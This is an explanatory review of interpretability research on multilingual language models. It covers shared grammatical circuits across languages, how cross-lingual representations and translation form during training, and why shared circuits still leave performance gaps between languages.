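The most influential neuron in layer 13 promotes different verbs depending on the sign of its activity, which in Gemma can be positive or negative. Its activity is positive after a plural subject, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative after a singular subject, which promotes "is" and "has". However, negative activity also promotes a few plural verbs, such as the Spanish "continúan" and the Italian "sembrano".

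Ferrando and Costa-jussà then found the direction along which the head's output varied most on English prompts, which separated singular from plural subjects. They added this direction to the head's output on Spanish prompts, or subtracted it:

$$a \leftarrow a \pm \alpha\, d_{\text{English}}$$

Here $a$ is the output of L13H7 at the last token, $d_{\text{English}}$ is the English direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the direction made the model prefer a plural Spanish verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it did the reverse. The top non-verb predictions stayed mostly the same.

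This is stronger evidence of a shared circuit than the antonym example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the published work traced the attention heads only in French. Here the same head writes the signal in both languages, and later components respond to the English signal in a Spanish sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only when the subject was plural. The evidence covers only three models from one family and two related languages.

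### Verbs that change and verbs that do not

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. In 24 of the languages, verbs change with the person or number of the subject. In four they do not, at least in the forms tested. English is in between, because regular verbs in the present tense change only after subjects like "she". Each prompt contained a verb, a request for its present tense and a pronoun.

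The team patched one attention head at a time from a prompt with one pronoun (the "clean" prompt) into a prompt with another (the "corrupted" one). They scored each head by how much of the difference between the two verb endings it restored:

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the clean prompt's ending minus the logit of the other ending. If $\Delta$ is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a head that raises it to 1 has restored half of the difference. The scores for all heads form a map of the circuit, and the team correlated these maps between languages within each model. Languages with changing verbs had similar maps, including languages that were not closely related.

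This score requires two different verb endings, so it cannot be used for languages such as Chinese, whose verbs don't change. To include those languages, the team measured only how much a head raised the logit of the correct verb. By this measure, two languages with changing verbs were much more similar to each other than to languages without them. English became more similar to the languages with changing verbs when the prompt called for a form like "walks". This is useful evidence because only the need for an ending changes while the language stays the same.

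The low similarity for unchanging verbs is harder to interpret. If the verb stays the same, changing the pronoun does not change the right answer, so patching has little to restore and the resulting maps may be mostly noise. The experiment therefore supports the idea that models use these heads when agreement requires them, but it is weak evidence that Chinese has a different circuit.

Gidi and colleagues also found that the important heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun in languages whose verbs change form, compared with 18% in the others. An important head shared by two languages usually divided its attention similarly in both. The study covered only attention heads, so different neurons could still process the signal in each language.

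### Similar circuits and shared circuits

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared English and Chinese on indirect object identification, in which a model reads about two people and completes a phrase such as "Robert gave a ring to" with the other person's name. The study measured how often each attention head in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, made a large contribution. The correlation between English and Chinese was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English. The important heads also had the same roles in both languages.

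The team then compared two models that had no training in common: GPT-2 Small, trained on English, and a version of CPM, trained on Chinese. The models had the same architecture, and both had developed duplicate-token, inhibition and mover heads like those in GPT-2 Medium. They differed in how they made a wrong answer less likely. GPT-2 used negative mover heads, which depend on the inhibition heads, while CPM used a head that reads directly from the duplicate-token heads. CPM's top prediction was the correct name on 57.5% of prompts, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2.

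The circuits in GPT-2 and CPM are similar, in that their components do the same jobs in the same arrangement. They are not shared, because a shared circuit uses the same components, with the same weights, in both languages, and GPT-2 and CPM are separate models. A plausible explanation for the similarity is that both models face the same problem. In both languages, someone who gives a ring usually gives it to another person, and two networks with the same architecture may solve this in the same way.

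A multilingual model could likewise learn similar circuits from each language independently. The overlap in BLOOM makes two complete copies unlikely, because there is no obvious reason for independent copies to use the same heads. But even a shared circuit does not prove that English helped the model learn Chinese, since the model may have learned the circuit from both at once. These claims need different evidence:

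| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The circuits are similar | Components have matching roles, as in GPT-2 and CPM |
| The circuits are shared | A signal from one language controls the other inside the same model, as in Gemma 2B |
| One language affected how the model learned the other | Changing the training in one language changes the result in the other |

### Grammatical features in many languages

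In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features for number, gender, tense and other grammatical properties in 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, to rebuild the layer's activity from a small number of active features. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a grammatical property from that activity, and found the 32 features with the most influence on each probe.

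For some properties, the overlap between languages reached 0.5, which means two sets of 32 features had about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When the team suppressed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%, close to chance. Suppressing only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a small group of widely shared features seems to carry most of the information the probes use.

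The team tested whether the features affect the models' own output by changing them during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to alter the tense, number or gender of a translation, usually without affecting the other properties. This did not work reliably for every property, and the team had to adjust the strength of the change for different properties and languages. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. The autoencoders learned from mostly English text, so they may have missed features that matter only in other languages.

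Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested for sharing more directly, without autoencoders or probes. They studied three constructions in four models and up to fifteen languages:

| Construction | English example |
|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man near the cabinet is", "The men near the cabinet are" |
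| Pronoun gender | "James lied because he", "Mary lied because she" |
| Missing object | "I know that she saw the", "I know what she saw." |

For each construction, the team trained a direction that controls the choice in one language. If $b$ is the model's activity on the sentence about the man, $s$ is its activity on the sentence about the men, and $a$ is a direction of length 1, they replaced $b$ with

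$$b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

This changes $b$ only along $a$. Training adjusts $a$ until the swap makes the model write "are" instead of "is". The team then used the same direction on sentences in other languages.

The directions worked significantly better in other languages than on unrelated constructions or arbitrary words. For all three constructions, they worked best between languages with similar grammar. Language family alone was a poor predictor of which languages shared the most.

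A direction might succeed just by linking translations, such as "is" and "are" with the Italian "è" and "sono". The best evidence against this is that the directions for number agreement and missing objects also worked with answer words that were not in their training examples. Boguraev and colleagues also argue that links between translations would not depend on grammatical similarity. This is less convincing because, in their data, languages with similar grammar also share more tokens and more words of common origin, which could make the links between translations stronger too.

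Some languages acted as hubs, meaning that directions transferred well both from them and to them. In mGPT, the one model for which the team examined training data, hubs were usually languages whose grammar resembled that of many others. The amount of training text in a language was weakly related to being a hub for number agreement and missing objects, but strongly related to being one for pronoun gender. These comparisons involved only 7 to 13 languages, and the team calls them suggestive.

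Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) also found the link with grammatical similarity in a larger study, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They selected the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Among 57 languages, those with more similar structure shared more of these units for subject-verb agreement.

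The same study found that grammatical rules within English share some of the same units. Subject-verb agreement ("she walks"), determiner-noun agreement ("these books") and agreement between a pronoun and the noun it refers to shared 15–23% of their units with one another, but only 6–8% with other grammatical rules. The overlap expected by chance is 1%. Disabling the units for a rule reduced accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop for each model ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma.

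### How a first language affects a second

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained bilingual GPT-2 models to test whether one language affects how a model learns another. Each model had one of 15 first languages, including German and Japanese, and English as its second. Training in the first language continued for all 64,000 steps, while English training began either at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps.

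The team tested the bilingual models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences and compared each with an English-only model that used the same tokenizer. Positive transfer was the share of pairs that only the bilingual model got right, and negative transfer was the share that only the English-only model got right. Counting them separately matters because overall accuracy stays the same if training on a first language corrects ten answers and spoils ten others.

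First languages with grammar less like that of English caused more negative transfer. The rank correlation between grammatical difference and negative transfer had a strength of 0.74 when English started after 48,000 steps, but only 0.37 when both languages started together, which could have been due to chance. Because a late start also means less English training, the team trained other models on the same unequal amounts of text but mixed the languages from the beginning. They then gave both kinds of model a translation in the first language before each English pair. The translation affected the models with mixed training less, especially in the harmful direction, so the order of training also matters.

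Models with similar first languages also used more of the same neurons and attention units for English grammar, but only if their English training started later. The correlation with grammatical distance was weak (about −0.25) and was based on 105 pairs from only 15 first languages. English-only models didn't show this pattern, which makes it more likely that the first language caused the overlap.

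When the prompt included a translation, the first language seemed to influence the model through attention. How much the attention units mattered for grammar depended on how similar the two languages were, while the importance of the MLP units did not. This fits the Gemma 2B results, where an attention head carries the number signal to the verb. However, Issam and colleagues did not trace a complete circuit, so their experiment shows that a first language affects how a model handles English grammar, but not that English reuses a first-language circuit.

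### What stays specific to one language

A second task in the study by Zhang and colleagues gives the clearest example of language-specific grammar. Given "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", a model should write "walked" in English but repeat the same verb form in Chinese. In Qwen2-0.5B, the same attention heads copied the verb in both languages, but in English the model also relied on its last few MLP layers. With those layers disabled, its top prediction was correct for 18% of English verbs, down from 58%. In Chinese, the figure stayed at about 25%.

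The late layers apparently help turn the copied verb into its English past tense, a step that Chinese does not need. The low starting accuracy in Chinese makes the comparison less exact, but the errors in English support this interpretation. Most of the wrong English predictions the team inspected were other forms of the right verb or words with a related meaning.

Two attention heads also favoured past-tense words and were active mainly in English. Disabling them hardly changed the rank of the correct verb, but present-tense forms rose by an average of 83 places, so the heads seem mainly to suppress the wrong tense. They also raised Chinese verbs followed by "了", which marks a completed action, so they are not exclusive to English.

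In Gemma 2B, too, some of the differences between languages are in the late layers. The layer 17 MLP contributed more to agreement in Spanish than in English, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found neurons there that were specific to languages other than English. A model can use the same signal for "plural" across languages and still need separate components to produce each language's verb forms.

Other parts of grammar have no exact equivalent from one language to another. Brinkmann and colleagues note that Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and that nouns with the same meaning can have different genders even in related languages. The word for "bridge", for example, is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish. A model could use the same "feminine" feature for both languages, but it would have to learn separately which nouns activate it in each.

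In addition to singular and plural, Arabic has a dual form for exactly two things. A direction learned from English distinguishes only one from many. Boguraev and colleagues point out that their method might show this direction transferring less well to such a language, but would not reveal how the model represents the dual. The model could extend the shared number signal or use separate components.

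## How cross-lingual mechanisms form during training

Multilingual models develop shared representations, and use facts learned in one language when working in another, even when nobody has deliberately given them translations. Developers usually train these models on separate documents in each language, and the only task is to predict the next token. A model could do this without connecting the French "chien" with the English "dog".

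Researchers have proposed several causes of cross-lingual mechanisms. Languages share some tokens, such as names and numerals, which could link their representations. Some web pages happen to contain translations, such as a flat advertised in both French and English. People also use different languages to describe the same world, so the words in each language may relate to each other in similar ways. A model with limited capacity can also save space by using one representation for several languages. All of these could act at once, so the most useful experiments change one and hold the others fixed.

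### Adding and removing translations

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) deliberately added translations to the training data. They trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models, each on 200 billion tokens of text that was 80% English and 20% Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. To keep the subject matter similar, 5% of every model's text came from the same translation datasets, whether or not the sentences were paired.

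After training, all four models shared middle-layer representations between the two languages to about the same degree. Each model peaked at about 0.7 on a correlation measure that ignores linear differences between the languages' representations. Translations in the training data may have sped up the early stages of this sharing. When the researchers steered the models to continue English stories in Finnish, the model trained on the most translations lost the least coherence during the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, and the model trained on none lost the most. However, even the model meant to have no translations may have seen some, because filters for web text don't catch them all.

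Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, addressed this by removing bilingual documents. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). About 2% of the text was in documents that mixed the two. The table shows average translation quality as a BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

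| Training text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| Only direct translations put back | 20.2 |
| Only other mixed-language text put back | 12.4 |

Direct translations, such as theses with abstracts in two languages, made up about 0.3% of all the text but restored most of the lost quality. Without bilingual documents, the English–German model answered in German only 44% of the time when asked to, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Its German answers were also less precise. In one, "kids" became "Familie" (family).

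The models' representations of whole sentences changed much less. At layer 12 of 24, a sentence's representation was closest to that of its correct translation 93.7% of the time with bilingual documents and 92.5% without them. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. Accidental translations therefore seem important for finding the right word, but not for giving sentences with similar meanings similar representations.

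Shao and colleagues also report that scores on tests of understanding and reasoning barely changed. This is weaker evidence because some scores were close to chance. The German models, for example, scored 23–25% on science questions that usually have four options. The three language pairs also share an alphabet. The filter checked each document separately, so it could have left a page and its translation in the training text as separate documents.

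Neither experiment explains what makes sentence representations align without paired text. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found evidence that similar structure contributes. They compared models each trained on a single language, including models from different laboratories. The geometry of the models' representations could be aligned across languages, and it matched better for larger models, models trained on more data, and more closely related languages.

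Shared weights can't explain this similarity, since the models had none. But two models can arrange concepts in similar ways while using different directions for them, just as two maps of the same city can have different orientations. Similar structure makes two languages easier to align, but something else must make a single model use the same directions for both.

### One fact in two languages

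In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied when a model merges what it learns in two languages. They trained models with about 2 million parameters on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. Each "language" was a set of sentence templates filled with random words. The two languages shared only the names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages, and the rest in only one.

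The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which they had learned them. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. Early in training, the less successful models went through a phase in which two different facts in the same language had more similar representations than the same fact in two languages. The team measured how well a model had merged the languages with a unification score:

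$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of representations of a fact in one language, $Y$ is the set for the same fact in the other language, and sim is their average cosine similarity. If different sentences about a fact have a similarity of 0.8 within a language but only 0.4 across languages, the score is 0.5. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with cross-lingual accuracy. Part of this correlation may come from the number of facts that appeared in both languages, which was also closely related to accuracy.

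The team then looked for what makes a model separate the languages. If people described in one language are more often born in Bern, recognising the language helps a model guess birthplaces before it has learned where any particular person was born. The team tested the effect of such differences by adding new facts that made each city and year equally common in both languages, or by adding the same facts in a way that increased the differences. Cross-lingual accuracy was consistently lowest when the differences were largest. Removing them helped even when no fact appeared in both languages.

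Transfer between the languages also depended on how easily the model could tell them apart. Models trained on individual letters transferred more facts when both languages were in lower case than when one was in capitals, even though the content was the same. Adding more sentence templates also increased transfer, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

These experiments suggest that translations can also help by presenting the same facts in both languages, which makes the language a less useful clue to the content. This probably doesn't explain the results of Shao and colleagues, because 0.3% of the text is too little to change the balance of subjects much. In their experiment, translations more likely taught the models which words correspond across languages.

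The invented languages leave out much of what makes transfer between real languages difficult. They have no grammar, and the questions require only one step of recall. Names and answers are spelled the same way in both languages, so the two versions of every fact share tokens. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model would merge facts about Michael Jordan from English text with facts from Japanese text, where his name has different tokens.

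Blum and colleagues found that four open models answered factual questions more consistently in languages that share more vocabulary with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. But these languages may also be related to English or have more training data, which could also explain the correlation. When the source language was Chinese or Japanese, vocabulary overlap explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

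Besides sharing tokens across languages, a tokenizer can affect alignment through how much of its vocabulary it gives each language. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares tokenizers with the same vocabulary size, made for 419 languages, 20 languages, five languages or a single pair. Representations in the first nine layers generally became more similar across languages as each language received more of the vocabulary. A larger share probably gives a language more tokens of its own, which should make it easier to recognise. If that were all that mattered, representations should have become less similar. A possible explanation is that knowledge becomes readable in earlier layers when the model has fewer word fragments to put together.

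There is little direct evidence on whether limited capacity causes models to share representations across languages. Leino and Tiedemann suggest it as a possible reason that their models shared representations without added translations, but they did not test it. Blum and colleagues tried models with a tenth and ten times as many parameters and found that size made little difference. But their small set of facts may have fit easily in all of the models, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has to learn the whole web.

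### From copying to translation

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, followed a larger model through its early training. It had 1.7 billion parameters and learned from about 37 billion tokens in nine languages, including Chinese, Indonesian and Japanese. Half of the text was English. The team saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 185 million tokens, for a total of 200.

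At each checkpoint, the team tested the model on translating 100 concepts in all 72 directions between the languages. Each prompt gave five examples and then a new word to translate, such as the English "dance" into German. In 4.4% of the 7,200 word pairs, a correct translation was identical to the original word. Another 18.5% shared some tokens, and the remaining 77.1% shared none.

Early in training, by 9.5 billion tokens, the model could repeat a word with 94.1% accuracy and passed more than 90% of tests of subject-verb agreement in six European languages. When asked to translate, it often copied instead. At 6.7 billion tokens, about a third of its outputs were answers copied from one of the examples. It then increasingly copied the word it was supposed to translate. At the peak, copies of either kind made up more than half of its outputs.

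After around 11 billion training tokens, the model began translating words that shared no tokens with their translations. The team uses this point to divide training into a copying phase and a translation phase. Translation improved earlier for word pairs with shared tokens, but those tokens could cause errors. Given the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), the model produced the French "irréparable" (irreparable), apparently by copying the first token and completing a French word.

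The model's final accuracy was 32.1%, but it had answered 57.8% of the word pairs correctly at one or more checkpoints, so it often lost answers it had got right. It was still improving when training stopped. EuroLLM, an open multilingual model of about the same size trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 61.1% on the same test.

Accidental translations may have contributed. The team estimated that the rate of matching sentences ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish. These rates are large enough to matter, though they are not directly comparable with those of Shao and colleagues because matching sentences could come from separate documents. However, how often each word in a pair appeared and how often the two appeared close together jointly explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first translated the pair, so most translations did not simply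 emerge once the two words had appeared together often enough in training.

### How copying and translation compete

To see where the model favours one answer over the other, Körner and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the two candidates after each layer:

$$m_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{translation}) - \log p_\ell(\text{source word})$$

A fall in $m_\ell$ from −1 to −3 between two layers means the model has moved towards copying, while a value above 0 means the translation is more probable than the copied word. For words of several tokens, the team averaged the tokens' log probabilities.

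The clearest moves towards copying came between layers 7 and 8 and between layers 12 and 13, and they lasted from the first phase until the end of training. Translation gained a little in most layers, especially those near the output, and the gains grew as training continued. The model therefore kept copying but learned to outweigh it with translation.

The upper layers also became less favourable to correct translations that shared tokens with the source word, although the model still usually produced them. This did not happen with translations that shared no tokens, which suggests that the model had learned to discourage copying in general, even where copying would help.

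The team next estimated which parameters had contributed most to copying during training. In the first phase, these were the value matrices of the attention heads in layers 0 to 2, which determine what information the heads carry over. In the second phase, parameters in layers 6 to 9 seemed to do most to reduce copying. The team tested both groups by doubling or halving their values, with these results late in training:

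| Parameters | Doubled | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–2 | Copying almost triples | Exact copies fall from 2,203 to 964; translation accuracy falls by less than 4 percentage points |
| Layers 6–9 | More copying of the source word and of the examples | More copying of the examples; little change in copying of the source word |

The first row is good evidence that the parameters in layers 0 to 2 help determine whether the model copies, because halving them mainly harmed translations for which copying tokens was useful. The second row is harder to interpret. The team suggests that layers 6 to 9 determine where to copy from, but if both changes make the model copy more from the examples, they may just disrupt parameters that work best at their trained values.

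Another experiment combined layers from different checkpoints. The team divided the model into bottom (layers 0–9), middle (10–15) and top (16–23) blocks, then inserted middle blocks from earlier in training between the fully trained bottom and top blocks. With a middle block taken after 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final translation accuracy. The middle layers had therefore nearly finished learning their part of translation well before the complete model could translate that accurately.

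The fully trained middle block did not improve earlier models by itself, but every combination with the trained bottom block gave some improvement. Using the trained bottom and middle blocks together also removed the early peak in copying, whereas using the trained bottom and top blocks raised the peak above that of the original model. Suppressing wrong copies thus seems to require the bottom and middle layers to work together. The logit lens shows the effect in the upper layers, so this would be easy to miss by looking only there.

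### Testing shared concepts during training

The layer swaps show when the middle block becomes useful, but they don't directly test what it represents. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, using a method that Dumas and colleagues had applied to finished models. The method replaces the concept that the model is translating with a concept averaged over several languages.

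The team tested 256 pairs of nouns and counted only complete words as correct. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as in normal translation, including early in training. When the output was Chinese or Russian, representations from English alone were no better than the average of other languages. This counts against the idea that the model first develops an English concept space and connects the other languages to it much later.

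What counts as "early" depends on the first checkpoint researchers can examine. EuroLLM's first available checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, more than the entire training run in *Copy First, Translate Later*. Apertus 8B, another multilingual model, already had shared concepts at its first checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. EuroLLM's training text also deliberately included translations, so the EuroLLM experiment shows when concepts become shared but not whether this would happen without translations.

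Inserting the shared concepts improved English output more than Chinese, and Chinese more than Russian. It also worked less well for rare words than for common ones. Many errors were close in meaning to the right word, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". The inserted representation apparently carried part of the meaning before the model could use it to produce the exact word.

Inserting the averaged concept improved some answers without improving the model's ability to translate. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model normally answered "avocado", but wrote the expected answer, "attorney", when the team inserted the averaged concept. This supports the earlier suspicion that averaging helps partly by resolving ambiguous words. The model also copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, but wrote "tower" after the insertion, so it may already have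 been able to translate the word.

Accuracy rose again in the last 10% of EuroLLM's training, particularly for languages with less data. In this period, the developers replaced translations that mostly involved English with translations between many languages. Körner and colleagues think the new translations improved alignment between languages. But the share of high-quality text also rose from 9% to 34.4%, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

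### Does translation grow out of copying?

The model copies before it translates, but this doesn't establish that translation depends on copying, and the underlying mechanisms may not form in that order. Körner and colleagues took the middle block from about 10 billion tokens into training and put the final bottom and top blocks around it. The middle block already helped at that point, slightly before the model produced its first translations without shared tokens. They think the bottom and middle blocks develop at the same time.

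In the finished model, translation seems to depend little on the copying parameters in layers 0 to 2. Halving them harmed words without shared tokens less than other words, but if translation relied heavily on these parameters, the harm should have been about equal. The test is incomplete because halving leaves part of the mechanism working, and other layers also contribute to copying. Feucht and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they disabled token-copying heads in Llama models and found that the models could still translate.

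Copying could still have helped translation develop, even if the finished model can translate without it. To test this, researchers would have to prevent or delay copying during training and see whether translation suffers. Olsson and colleagues ran the reverse kind of experiment on in-context learning, making the induction circuit easier to form by building part of it into the architecture, and in-context learning appeared earlier. There is no equivalent experiment for translation.

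The small model of Exoo and colleagues provides stronger evidence that new circuits build on earlier ones, because its newly learned lookup supplied numbers to an addition mechanism that already worked. For copying and translation, the closest evidence is that some of the meaning-copying heads in OLMo-2 had copied single tokens earlier in training, so they may have adapted an existing mechanism to a new purpose. In the nine-language model, the evidence so far fits better with translation developing alongside copying and gradually outweighing it in the output.

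## Why shared circuits do not give equal performance across languages

A model can share representations and circuits between languages and still do much better in English. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that Gemini-3.7-Flash, a recent Google model, scored 99.2 on mathematical reasoning in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages, which have little training text. On reading questions, it scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages. The scores of openly available models dropped much more.

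A model can also have similar average scores in two languages but answer different questions correctly in each. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), GPT-5 and three other commercial models each had English and Persian scores that differed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Yet each model got 13.6–19.6% of the questions right in only one of the two languages. Some of this may be chance, since a model can also give different answers when asked the same question twice in one language.

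The performance gap between languages depends on how hard the task is. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models on tasks that require following an algorithm. Accuracy was close to 100% in every language on the simplest versions, and gaps appeared only at intermediate complexity. Small losses may add up over many steps. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 97% in Tamil would complete 20 steps correctly 82% of the time in English and 54% in Tamil.

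A shared circuit helps only if the prompt reaches it and the model can use its result. Failures can occur at several stages, and researchers have repaired some of them by changing activity inside the model:

| Stage | Example of a failure | Have interventions repaired it? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the shared space | An Arabic word arrives as meaningless fragments | Not directly |
| Engaging the right circuit | A sum in words makes little use of the circuit for digits | Yes for facts and antonyms, not yet for sums |
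| Passing results on | The model links an American actress to Canada and continues from there | In a worked example |
| Producing the word | The English answer appears in the middle layers, but the model writes the wrong Korean word | Yes, in one model |

### Words that arrive in pieces

The small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained did worse in Arabic even when all five languages had equal shares of the training text. Their balanced tokenizer still split Arabic words into an average of 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 for English. It also cut Arabic words in less useful places, such as splitting "al-radar" (the radar) into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". By the team's measure, 89% of the Arabic fragments had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones.

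The first few layers have to reassemble fragmented words before the model can work on their meaning. In languages whose words were more fragmented, the team found weaker links from the token vectors to the features needed for a task. Given the prompt "Football, cycling, baseball are all", the model with balanced training failed only in Arabic. Strengthening its features for sports produced the right answer.

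This suggests that the later parts of the circuit work in Arabic but receive too weak a signal. It doesn't show that the fragments are the cause, because the team did not change how the tokenizer split the words. Training the same model with a tokenizer that splits Arabic words at meaningful boundaries would test whether they are. Further training on Arabic and German made the models better at assembling words in those languages, but further training on Chinese increased fragmentation.

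### Sums in digits and sums in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that accuracy depends on engaging a particular circuit, in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with two or three numbers of two or three digits. They wrote every problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, so "44 + 22 =" also appeared as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals".

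To find the circuits, the team used attribution patching between each problem and a version with the plus and minus signs swapped. In a format where the model is mostly wrong, the usual score, based on the correct answer, would pick out components that could have given that answer, rather than the ones the model used. The team therefore used the model's own answers:

$$m(z) = \log P(\hat{y} \mid z) - \log P(\hat{y}' \mid z)$$

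where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to the original problem, $\hat{y}'$ is its answer to the swapped version, and $z$ is the prompt it is reading. The circuit for each format was the 1% of MLP units with the highest average scores at the last token.

| | Digits | English words | Spanish words | Italian words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 87.4% | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Overlap with the digit circuit | – | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
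| Share of each circuit's units in common | – | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Correlation between overlap and accuracy | – | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Even the Italian overlap is far above the chance level of 0.005. Across the 13 models, those whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit tended to be better at sums in English words, and the same was true in Spanish. The Italian correlation was not statistically significant. Spanish and Italian had almost the same overlap but very different accuracy, so overlap doesn't explain everything. The largest drop was between digits and English words, so much of the difficulty comes from the format rather than the language.

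For each problem, the team then added up the attribution scores of the units in the digit circuit to measure how much the model used that circuit. Problems that the model solved tended to have higher totals. The correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively.

When a model hardly used the digit circuit, its answer was almost always wrong. Its answer was more likely to be right when it used the circuit more, but whether it would be right was also harder to predict. This makes sense if the circuit is necessary for a correct answer but other steps can fail. For example, an addition circuit that receives 40 instead of 44 will give the wrong sum, and a model can also compute the right sum but write the wrong word.

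The team checked this result with activation patching. While the model read the swapped problem, they replaced the activity of the digit circuit's units with their activity from the original problem in the same format. This moved the model's preference back towards its original answer, and the shift was stronger on problems the model had solved. The correlation between the strength of the shift and whether the model had solved the problem was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and it was much larger than for random units.

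The digit circuit therefore has a causal influence on answers to sums written in words, and that influence is greater when the model is right. This doesn't establish that failure to engage the circuit causes the errors, because easier sums might both engage the circuit more and be more likely to come out right. A more direct test would take a sum that the model gets wrong in Italian, insert the circuit's activity from the same sum in digits, and check whether the model then gets it right. The measurements also cover only the last token, so they can't show whether the problem began earlier, when the model read the number words.

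For predicting errors, a simpler measure often works better. Answer entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens just before it answers. De Varda and colleagues compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, alongside three other predictors:

| Variation in correctness explained | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the digit circuit | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
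| Answer entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

Circuit use still added information in all three languages. It also predicted correctness at least as well as two classifiers trained to do so from the model's activity, although measuring it requires no correct answers.

When the team chose problems so that accuracy was 80% in every format, each format's circuit, not just the digit circuit, predicted success in every other format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. We would expect this if all four formats use some of the same arithmetic components to different degrees. The team didn't identify what those components compute, and says it has no theory of when the relationship should hold.

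### Facts the model fails to retrieve

Researchers have repaired failures of this kind in factual recall. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.2 3B questions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish about facts such as the main religion of Thailand. The model answered 21.3% correctly. The team used the logit lens to check whether the English answer had been the top prediction in the middle layers. In 78.3% of the errors it had not been, so the model had apparently failed to retrieve the fact. In the other 21.7%, the English answer had been the top prediction, but the model did not write its equivalent in the right language.

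Some of the retrieval failures may involve facts that the model doesn't know in any language. But the model also seemed less likely to recognise which relation the question was about when the prompt wasn't in English. In layer 16, a word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top prediction for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages.

To strengthen this signal, the team averaged the model's layer 3 activity over prompts with five worked examples, doubled the resulting vector, and added it to the model's activity on prompts without examples. The relation and the English answer then appeared more often in later layers, and the attention heads that matter most for recalling facts in English became more active. One vector worked for all ten types of fact and all five languages. This is good causal evidence that the model can retrieve some facts it normally misses,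 though putting five examples in the prompt worked better. The lens may favour English, so the result does not establish that the model retrieves facts as English words.

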